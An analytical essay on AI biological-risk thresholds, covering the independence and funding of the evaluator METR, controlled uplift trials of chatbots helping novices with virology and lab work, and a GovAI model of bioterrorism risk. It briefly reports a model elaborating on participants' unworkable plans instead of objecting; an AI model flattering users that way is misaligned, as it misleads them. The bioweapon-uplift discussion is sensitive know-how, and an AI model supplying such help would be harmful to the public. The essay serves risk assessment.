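METR still accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. Gyges objects that these are worth millions of dollars and that an organisation that accepts them is not independent. METR uses the tokens to run its tests, so they are closer to free samples given to a laboratory than to income. But if a company withdrew them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less testing.

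The claim about Anthropic shares depends on a longer chain. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic and also fund charities, and some of that charitable money reaches METR. Parts of this are easy to confirm. Open Philanthropy supported the organisation METR split off from, and METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, among its supporters. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR all along, but admits there is no proof.

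METR receives money from Anthropic shareholders indirectly, with one or two steps in between. It does not publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on that money.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That would remove the donor's personal gain but leave an incentive for the grantee, because a charity whose shares rise in value has more to give away. The incentive is faint, though, because METR's staff would have to believe that a more favorable report would raise Anthropic's value and that some of the gain would reach them in later grants.

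Anthropic has much more direct influence over METR through the terms on which it grants access:

- For a review of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.
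- In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers so.
- For a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could then review and edit it.

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable under terms like these, whoever its donors are.

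METR has still published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument about automated AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It said a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the report that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. This was awkward for Anthropic, although investors may have welcomed such fast progress shortly before the company's stock-market flotation.

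Bak-Coleman's argument is about structure and does not depend on any finding being wrong. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a "reasonable person" outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading a full account of its staff's conflicts. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same arrangement with oil companies and a charity supported by oil money.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a follow-up post, examines the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company being tested or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or soon might. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One METR employee had left OpenAI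 before contributing to a report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist for that report did not mention it. During the autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company.

METR disclosed those talks itself, so readers could take them into account. By METR's own test, though, I expect many reasonable people would trust the assessment less. A longer look-back period and a ban on job talks during an evaluation would address both cases, and neither change requires new donors.

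METR has a subtler conflict of interest that bears more directly on thresholds. Its *Published company policies* offers developers example safety frameworks and advice on writing their own. METR helped invent threshold policies, still helps companies write them and also assesses those companies, so it is unlikely to conclude that thresholds were a mistake.

Other ways of funding evaluators also have problems. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work, as in longer-established industries. That would make them less reliant on wealthy donors, but more reliant on the companies they test if those companies paid them.

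### Findings that cut against the funders

The critics suspect that donors who fear AI might want alarming results, and that donors who own Anthropic shares might want reassuring results about the company. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is evidence against the second suspicion but not the first, because it suggested the danger might be greater than Anthropic had said.

A finding that AI does less than people think would be better evidence against a bias towards alarm, and METR has published one. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers believed the tools had made them faster, but they took 19% longer with them. METR advertises this study to potential donors in *Why donate?*, next to its better-known finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months.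 RAND, which has also taken Open Philanthropy money, reported in 2024 that access to chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the quality of plans for a biological attack.

These examples show that researchers with this funding can publish results that weaken the case for concern, but not that they do so as often as other researchers would. Bak-Coleman points to a review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, which found that company-funded drug and device studies reported favourable results roughly a quarter more often than other studies. A sponsor can get that effect without falsifying anything, for instance by funding comparisons that its product is likely to win. A chatbot experiment with no search-engine group has a similar flaw, because it can't show whether the chatbot helps more than a search engine would. Funding is therefore a good reason to check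 a study's design, but not enough to judge the study by.

The money probably had its largest effect on the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy's grant to Epoch pays for research on how fast AI is advancing and is classified under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, above all losing control of AI. People worried mainly about fraud, discrimination or lost jobs would have commissioned other research and perhaps written other thresholds. This is the strongest form of the origin claim. It means the list of thresholds may leave out important harms, but the dangers on the list could still be real.

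### Adoption outside the network

Governments and large companies took up thresholds quickly, which weakens the critics' case, since it would be stronger if only effective altruists took thresholds seriously. METR's founding statement already cited a speech by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for the idea. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon later published policies too, though none of them needed the movement's money.

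Adoption shows that people with no loyalty to effective altruism, and some with commercial reasons to object, found the idea acceptable, but it is not independent confirmation. METR has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it advises the European AI Office. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, had Tallinn among the donors to its safety research fund. Copying a policy also demands little of a company while no model has reached a threshold.

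Concern that arose without the movement's money would be stronger evidence. In 2000, fourteen years before Open Philanthropy began, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that new technologies, including genetic engineering, would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. A closer precedent began with an invitation from a Swiss government laboratory to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company. The company's researchers and their co-authors reported in 2022 that they had reversed their AI system's goal so that it selected for toxicity, and that in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

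Neither case involved a chatbot coaching a novice, and the second concerned chemical weapons. Researchers with Open Philanthropy grants do seem to have contributed a good deal to the specific threat model behind today's biological thresholds, but not to the broader worry that software could make biological or chemical weapons easier to design.

### The critics' money

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed Leading the Future, a political action committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Their financial interest in light regulation is at least as clear as Moskovitz's and Tallinn's in Anthropic's reputation, and their money is more directly connected to the message it supports.

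The critics' funding, like METR's, doesn't show whether their claims are right. 1a3orn's best argument, that the experiments had no control groups, would be just as sound if Andreessen Horowitz had paid for it.

Industry money can also steer attention. Most of it has gone into campaigns, and I know of no uplift study that the committee has funded. A study that found no uplift would help the committee's cause more than another accusation about donors.

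## How much does AI help people do dangerous biology?

Models from 2025 helped novices a great deal with written biology problems but gave them little measurable help with laboratory work. Researchers have tested 2026 models almost entirely with written tests, so nobody knows whether the gap persists. The evidence comes from a few controlled uplift studies, all of which came after the first threshold policies.

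### Plans on paper

RAND and OpenAI published the first controlled studies in January 2024. RAND compared attack plans made with and without chatbots and found no significant benefit from using them. OpenAI set tasks for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

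Anthropic has since run several controlled planning trials. In the trial it reported with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people, whom Anthropic described as novices, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone had the internet, and some also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans, which averaged 25% for people with the internet alone, 42% for those with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those with Claude Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors.

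Anthropic divided 63 by 25 to get an uplift of about 2.5. Its threat analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the level of significant extra risk at 5. Opus 4 was under the limit, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. This was one of its reasons for activating level 3 safeguards.

Anthropic's later trials used trained biologists. In one trial, reported in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

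| Group | People | Average fatal errors (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But the best protocol contained two fatal errors, and Anthropic had said it would consider an average of fewer than 1.8 notable. The group with Opus 4.6 also did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, which had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours of work. With groups this small, a difference of one or two errors between models may be due to the participants or the schedule.

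In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to design a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were similar to those for earlier models. The model had plenty of knowledge but was poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Graders noticed that it sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of objecting. Experts, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios.

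The company that sells the model also designs these trials and decides what counts as a worrying result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven developers, with having run such a trial by the middle of 2025. It presumably left out OpenAI's study because that study concerned such an old model. MCNAIR reviewed the biological assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and urged Anthropic to expand its trials with people and to work with outsiders on new tests.

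### Novices who beat experts on a computer

The largest gains come from a study that involved no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to both weapons and medicine. Ten of the novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. The models were mostly from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

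With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, making accuracy about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, roughly quadrupled.

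On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for virologists. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the written results come from just ten novices.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. So the novices missed much of the help the models could have given, sometimes because they overruled a correct answer.

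AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where participants averaged 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave participants the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so this result is weak evidence either way.

### The Active Site trial

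Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the only large trial in a wet lab. Benchmark results from early 2025 had made it pressing to find out whether a novice could use AI's troubleshooting ability to do laboratory work. According to a METR (2026) post by someone who helped run the trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

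Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were fairly similar to the people with basic technical training in Anthropic's lower threshold. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

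The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Together, the five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Both groups learned safety rules and took a four-hour lesson on using chatbots, but received no other training. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

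Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, which was how many people would complete all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA, or molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
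| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| **All three core tasks** | **4 (5.2%)** | **5 (6.6%)** |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task is significant, at 80% against 63%. That result deserves some caution because people knew which group they were in before they decided whether to keep attending, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for comparing several tasks.

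Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, which suggests that AI got people further into the work even when they didn't finish it.

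The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Each had a representative on the advisory board. But the funders had little chance to influence the headline result, because Hong and colleagues had fixed the main measure in advance and the judges didn't know which group's work they were assessing.

### Why nine successes settle so little

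The 95% confidence interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled estimate's interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) The trial's results are therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the chance of success, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

Suppose AI doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks from 4% to 8%. On average, 77 people with AI would produce about six successes, and 76 people with only the internet would produce about three. But by chance, the AI group would have four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time, and the internet group would have five or more about a fifth of the time. Both would happen together about one time in twenty, which is not rare enough to rule out a doubling.

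Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting many more people to succeed, 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey in which forecasters and experts predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

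The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so AI almost certainly did not add the 21.6 points that the researchers had planned for. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The trial is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist in two months. Critics overstate the result if they cite it as proof that AI gives no uplift, as does anyone who cites the 1.4 figure as a measured gain.

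The trial also showed that five beginners could complete the core tasks without AI, but not that they could have made a virus by themselves. They had a fully equipped laboratory and ready supplies, did the tasks separately, and worked on a simplified version of the cloning.

In an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

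After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes in total. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group but describes only one additional success, which would make two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is a poor guide to what people could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to reveal uplift, because most people could do much of it without AI. Active Site's core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them, with or without AI.

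### Why the results diverge

Anthropic's figure of 2.5 is a ratio of average marks for a written plan, Zhang and colleagues' 4.2 is a ratio of odds on exam-style questions, and Active Site's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates at physical tasks. Because these ratios measure different things, they don't show that AI helps three times as much on a computer as in a laboratory.

A rubric gives credit for the parts of a plan that would work, but in a laboratory one fatal error can make the whole attempt fail. A model that improves most steps and gets one badly wrong can therefore raise scores a good deal without helping anyone finish. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Opus 4 earned 63% of the marks, though all their plans contained critical errors.

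Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice with a failing experiment may not know which facts are relevant. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the right follow-up question. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so encouraging participants to ask more questions might not have helped.

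Some knowledge is also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that their machines didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, though its answers were often long enough to slow people down.

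High scores on the older benchmarks are becoming less useful for judging how much AI helps people do dangerous biology. Epoch AI has pointed out that models quickly approached perfect marks on most public multiple-choice tests of the subject. Newer tests try to capture ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may be tidier than what a scientist sees at the bench. These tests are more realistic, but they still measure the model alone rather than a novice using it.

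### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The small effect in the Active Site trial has two main explanations. If novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, newer and better chatbots would not help them much, but if they failed because the chatbots gave them wrong answers, better ones might help a lot.

The tacit-knowledge explanation has a long history in the study of weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even state programmes struggled because the necessary expertise belonged to particular people and teams and was hard to pass on in documents. A chatbot mostly supplies text, so on this view it cannot remove the main obstacle. Anthropic was unsure about this when it released Opus 4. The experts it had surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, but some suspected that people exaggerated how much of a barrier it was.

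In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reported evidence for the other explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They had read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a good model ought to have helped.

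In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, and according to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the right pieces but a method that could not work. That left 29 people with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate was therefore 41% (12 ÷ 29), about twice the 21% (12 ÷ 56) that the original coding implied.

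In the conversations, the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

A comparison between tasks in the original trial suggests that hands-on skill was not the only barrier. If it had been, AI should have helped most with the computer work in cloning and least with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Instead, the AI group did better at growing cells, where a model could supply step-by-step instructions, and slightly worse at cloning, where the models often produced wrong DNA sequences.

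Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Suppose perfect advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would then have succeeded, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. That would be a substantial gain, about 1.8 times the internet group's rate on this one task, but two-thirds of the AI group would still have failed. The real figure could be lower, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. It could be higher if a better model also helped people fix their laboratory mistakes.

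Rodriguez and colleagues worked backwards from a known result and tested the new models without new participants. SecureBio had also taken a position in this debate a week earlier, when Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so they consider inexperience a weak defence.

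Their evidence that basic skills are easy to learn is mostly the number of people who have learned them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living systems. Most of those people had teachers, though, and someone planning an attack might not. The Active Site trial is better evidence, because 55% of the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells in eight weeks. But only 7% completed all three core tasks, which is evidence against the remaining skills being easy too.

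The reanalysis makes tacit knowledge a weaker explanation than it seemed in February, at least for cloning. Wrong advice accounts for a large share of the failures on that task, and developers can correct it by training better models. They may not be able to remove the rest of the difficulty that way.

Poor judgement also limits how much the AI models of 2026 can help. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked each agent to choose the next experiment. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Tests with a one-sentence hint showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice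 probably could not.

That suggests trained people may gain more from AI than beginners do, which would matter for the upper biological thresholds, since they concern help for experts. The evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than the students, though not significantly. But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that people might get this impression because they miss errors outside their own field.

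### The trial nobody has run

By early December 2026, nobody had published a wet-lab trial of comparable size using a 2026 model. The models in the Active Site trial were out of date when its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Decisions about whether newer models have reached a biological threshold therefore depend on planning trials, expert opinion and benchmarks, all of which can be poor guides to what a person can do in a laboratory.

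GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* attributes the problem to timing, since a long trial does not fit between two commercial model releases. It recommends a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, and identifies a shortage of people who can run them as a bigger obstacle than cost. It also recommends starting pilot studies with experts now, because studies with experts will be harder to design.

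Repeating the same trial with a newer model might not be enough to detect a benefit from AI. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and Active Site had about 76 per group. Researchers could instead give participants more time, or choose tasks that perhaps a third of people can complete unaided. They could also use progress through the intermediate steps as the main measure, since Hong and colleagues found the most consistent signs of help there.

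## How likely is that help to lead to a biological attack?

Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons, and there is no known case of AI helping anyone carry out such an attack. The critics' case is strongest here. Coaching a novice through laboratory work leads to mass death only if the novice wants to kill on a large scale, prefers a virus to a bomb, and manages to make and release the virus before the police notice. Laboratory trials cannot measure how likely those conditions are to be met.

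### The record of attacks

Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a 2022 review cited in Righetti's 2025 GovAI study, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Five of them died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Georgetown University researcher Steph Batalis estimates that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. States have killed more people, including hundreds in the 1970s through Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme, but no terrorist has ever started an epidemic.

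Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closer than most groups to having the means for a biological attack. It spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to Righetti. It tried to produce botulinum toxin, but its fermenters probably failed because they weren't sterile, and its attempts at spraying failed too. It also failed with anthrax before turning to sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

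In 1995 cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. According to Transformer, they had planned to spray it as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds or thousands, but they punctured plastic bags with umbrella tips and let the liquid leak out.

Both sides can use this case. A wealthy organisation failed at several steps, so good advice about one of them might not have been enough. But a knowledgeable adviser might have spotted the contaminated fermenters and the poor plan for releasing the sarin. Most tests of AI models concern producing a pathogen, and researchers know less about how much AI would help with the rest of an attack.

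The critics can cite the lack of any deliberate epidemic in the past 50 years against claims that such attacks were always likely, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible rather than 1% a year. At 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would still be 61% (0.99⁵⁰), and at 0.15% a year it would be 93%. The chance falls below 5% only if the risk is about 6% a year or more. Would-be attackers also had no AI to help them for nearly all of that time, so the record mostly reflects the risk without it.

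### Too little will, or too little skill?

One explanation for why biological attacks are extremely rare is that hardly anyone wants to carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, but Batalis told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

Even people who want to kill have reasons not to use a contagious disease. Bombs are simpler, and the disease may kill the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. If biological attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, better laboratory help from AI would change little.

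The other explanation is that people who want to attack lack the skill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes this view in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", warning that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence for it, since the cult had the will and the money.

The two explanations overlap, because difficulty also puts people off. Righetti points out that someone who expects to spend a year on a weapon with a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects to need three months and have a 20% chance.

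The large number of harmless biologists is weaker evidence for the first explanation than it seems. Righetti estimates that about 22,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make and release a dangerous virus alone, and that about 0.3 in a million of them would try in any year. At that rate, the expected number of attempts in 30 years is only 0.2 (22,000 × 30 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000), so it is not surprising that none of them has done it. But if AI gave ten million more people the same ability, even a rate ten times lower would mean an attempt about every three years.

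The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher, so the deadliest of the recent attacks probably came from someone who would not have needed a chatbot. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

### GovAI's risk model

Righetti's study tries to convert capability test results into a yearly risk. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out anthrax, states, and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so it does not estimate the total biological risk.

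The model compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, such graduates use AI to write attack plans that judges chosen by the US national security community rate as satisfactory.

The table gives Righetti's central estimates for four of the six inputs. Where there are two figures, the second is for the future with AI.

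| Input | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

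The other two inputs are a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

For the biologists today, the first three rows give about 20,000 capable people (150,000 × 20% × 67%). At 0.3 attempts per million a year, they would make one attempt about every 165 years. Adding the other two groups and multiplying by 20% gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16%. Righetti's figure is slightly lower, at 0.15%, because it comes from simulations that draw each input from a range.

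In the AI scenario, the chance rises about sevenfold to roughly 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. By the table's figures, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk today but only a fifth in the AI scenario, where science and engineering graduates account for most of it.

Righetti concludes that AI this capable would justify targeted safeguards and "demands action, but not overreaction". According to the study, today's risk is much smaller than other public health priorities. This conclusion is more modest than the critics' picture of the field suggests.

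The sevenfold increase also depends on a test result that nobody has reported. The Active Site trial, which used models from 2025 and different tasks, produced no evidence that AI had passed Righetti's first test.

### The weakest assumption

The least certain input is the number of people who would try. For graduates, Righetti estimates 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million a year, a hundredfold range. The estimate draws on past attempts to acquire biological weapons, which suggest about 0.01 per million, and on attempts to assassinate American presidents, which suggest about 0.1. Experts and forecasters in an earlier survey gave answers from 0.01 to 100 per million, though Righetti thought some had misread the question.

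Official records may not show every attempt, because police may never hear of one that someone abandons and may not publicise one they stop. Public records suggest about one American incident every three years involving ricin, a plant poison. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was more than ten a year. Intelligence agencies may have better information, but outsiders can't check it.

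The model's results are proportional to this input. If only a tenth as many people would try, the yearly chance of an epidemic falls to about 0.015% without AI and 0.1% with it, and the extra expected deaths fall from 12,000 a year to 1,200, but the sevenfold increase stays the same. Uplift studies can therefore help show how much AI multiplies the risk even when nobody knows how large the risk is without AI.

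Part of that increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the rate at which people without doctorates try, because success would look more likely. Without that doubling, the table's figures give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

The chance that a released virus would spread is also uncertain. Righetti puts it at 20%, but bases this partly on private conversations and withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so a critic may reasonably give the estimate little weight. Experts who answered a survey question about whether a suitable virus design already exists tended to fall into two camps, with few in between.

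Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their middle estimates were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, a little below Righetti's. The reviewers had seen a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered and may have stayed close to it, so their estimates support the model less than independent ones would. Their answers also varied so much that some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

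Righetti used to work at Open Philanthropy, so the critics could object to the source. But the study sets out its main inputs, and readers can change them in an online version of the model. A critic who thinks that almost nobody wants to start an epidemic can enter a lower number and see how much the estimated risk falls.

### What 77 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute took the simpler approach of asking people for their overall judgement. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, it surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Overall, they predicted a 27% success rate for the AI group, though their predictions varied widely. The actual rate was 5%.

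Parry and colleagues report that the virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40%. The experienced forecasters predicted 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking may be partly due to luck, but the result is a good reason to test expert alarm about AI's usefulness before accepting it.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

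The forecasters therefore shifted toward the critics' view when the evidence did, but only slightly. One reason may be that they never saw novices as the main source of risk. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether a chatbot can teach a beginner to clone DNA.

Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that a new trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completing the core tasks. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an outbreak was then 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, this difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean roughly 400 extra expected deaths a year (0.004 × 100,000).

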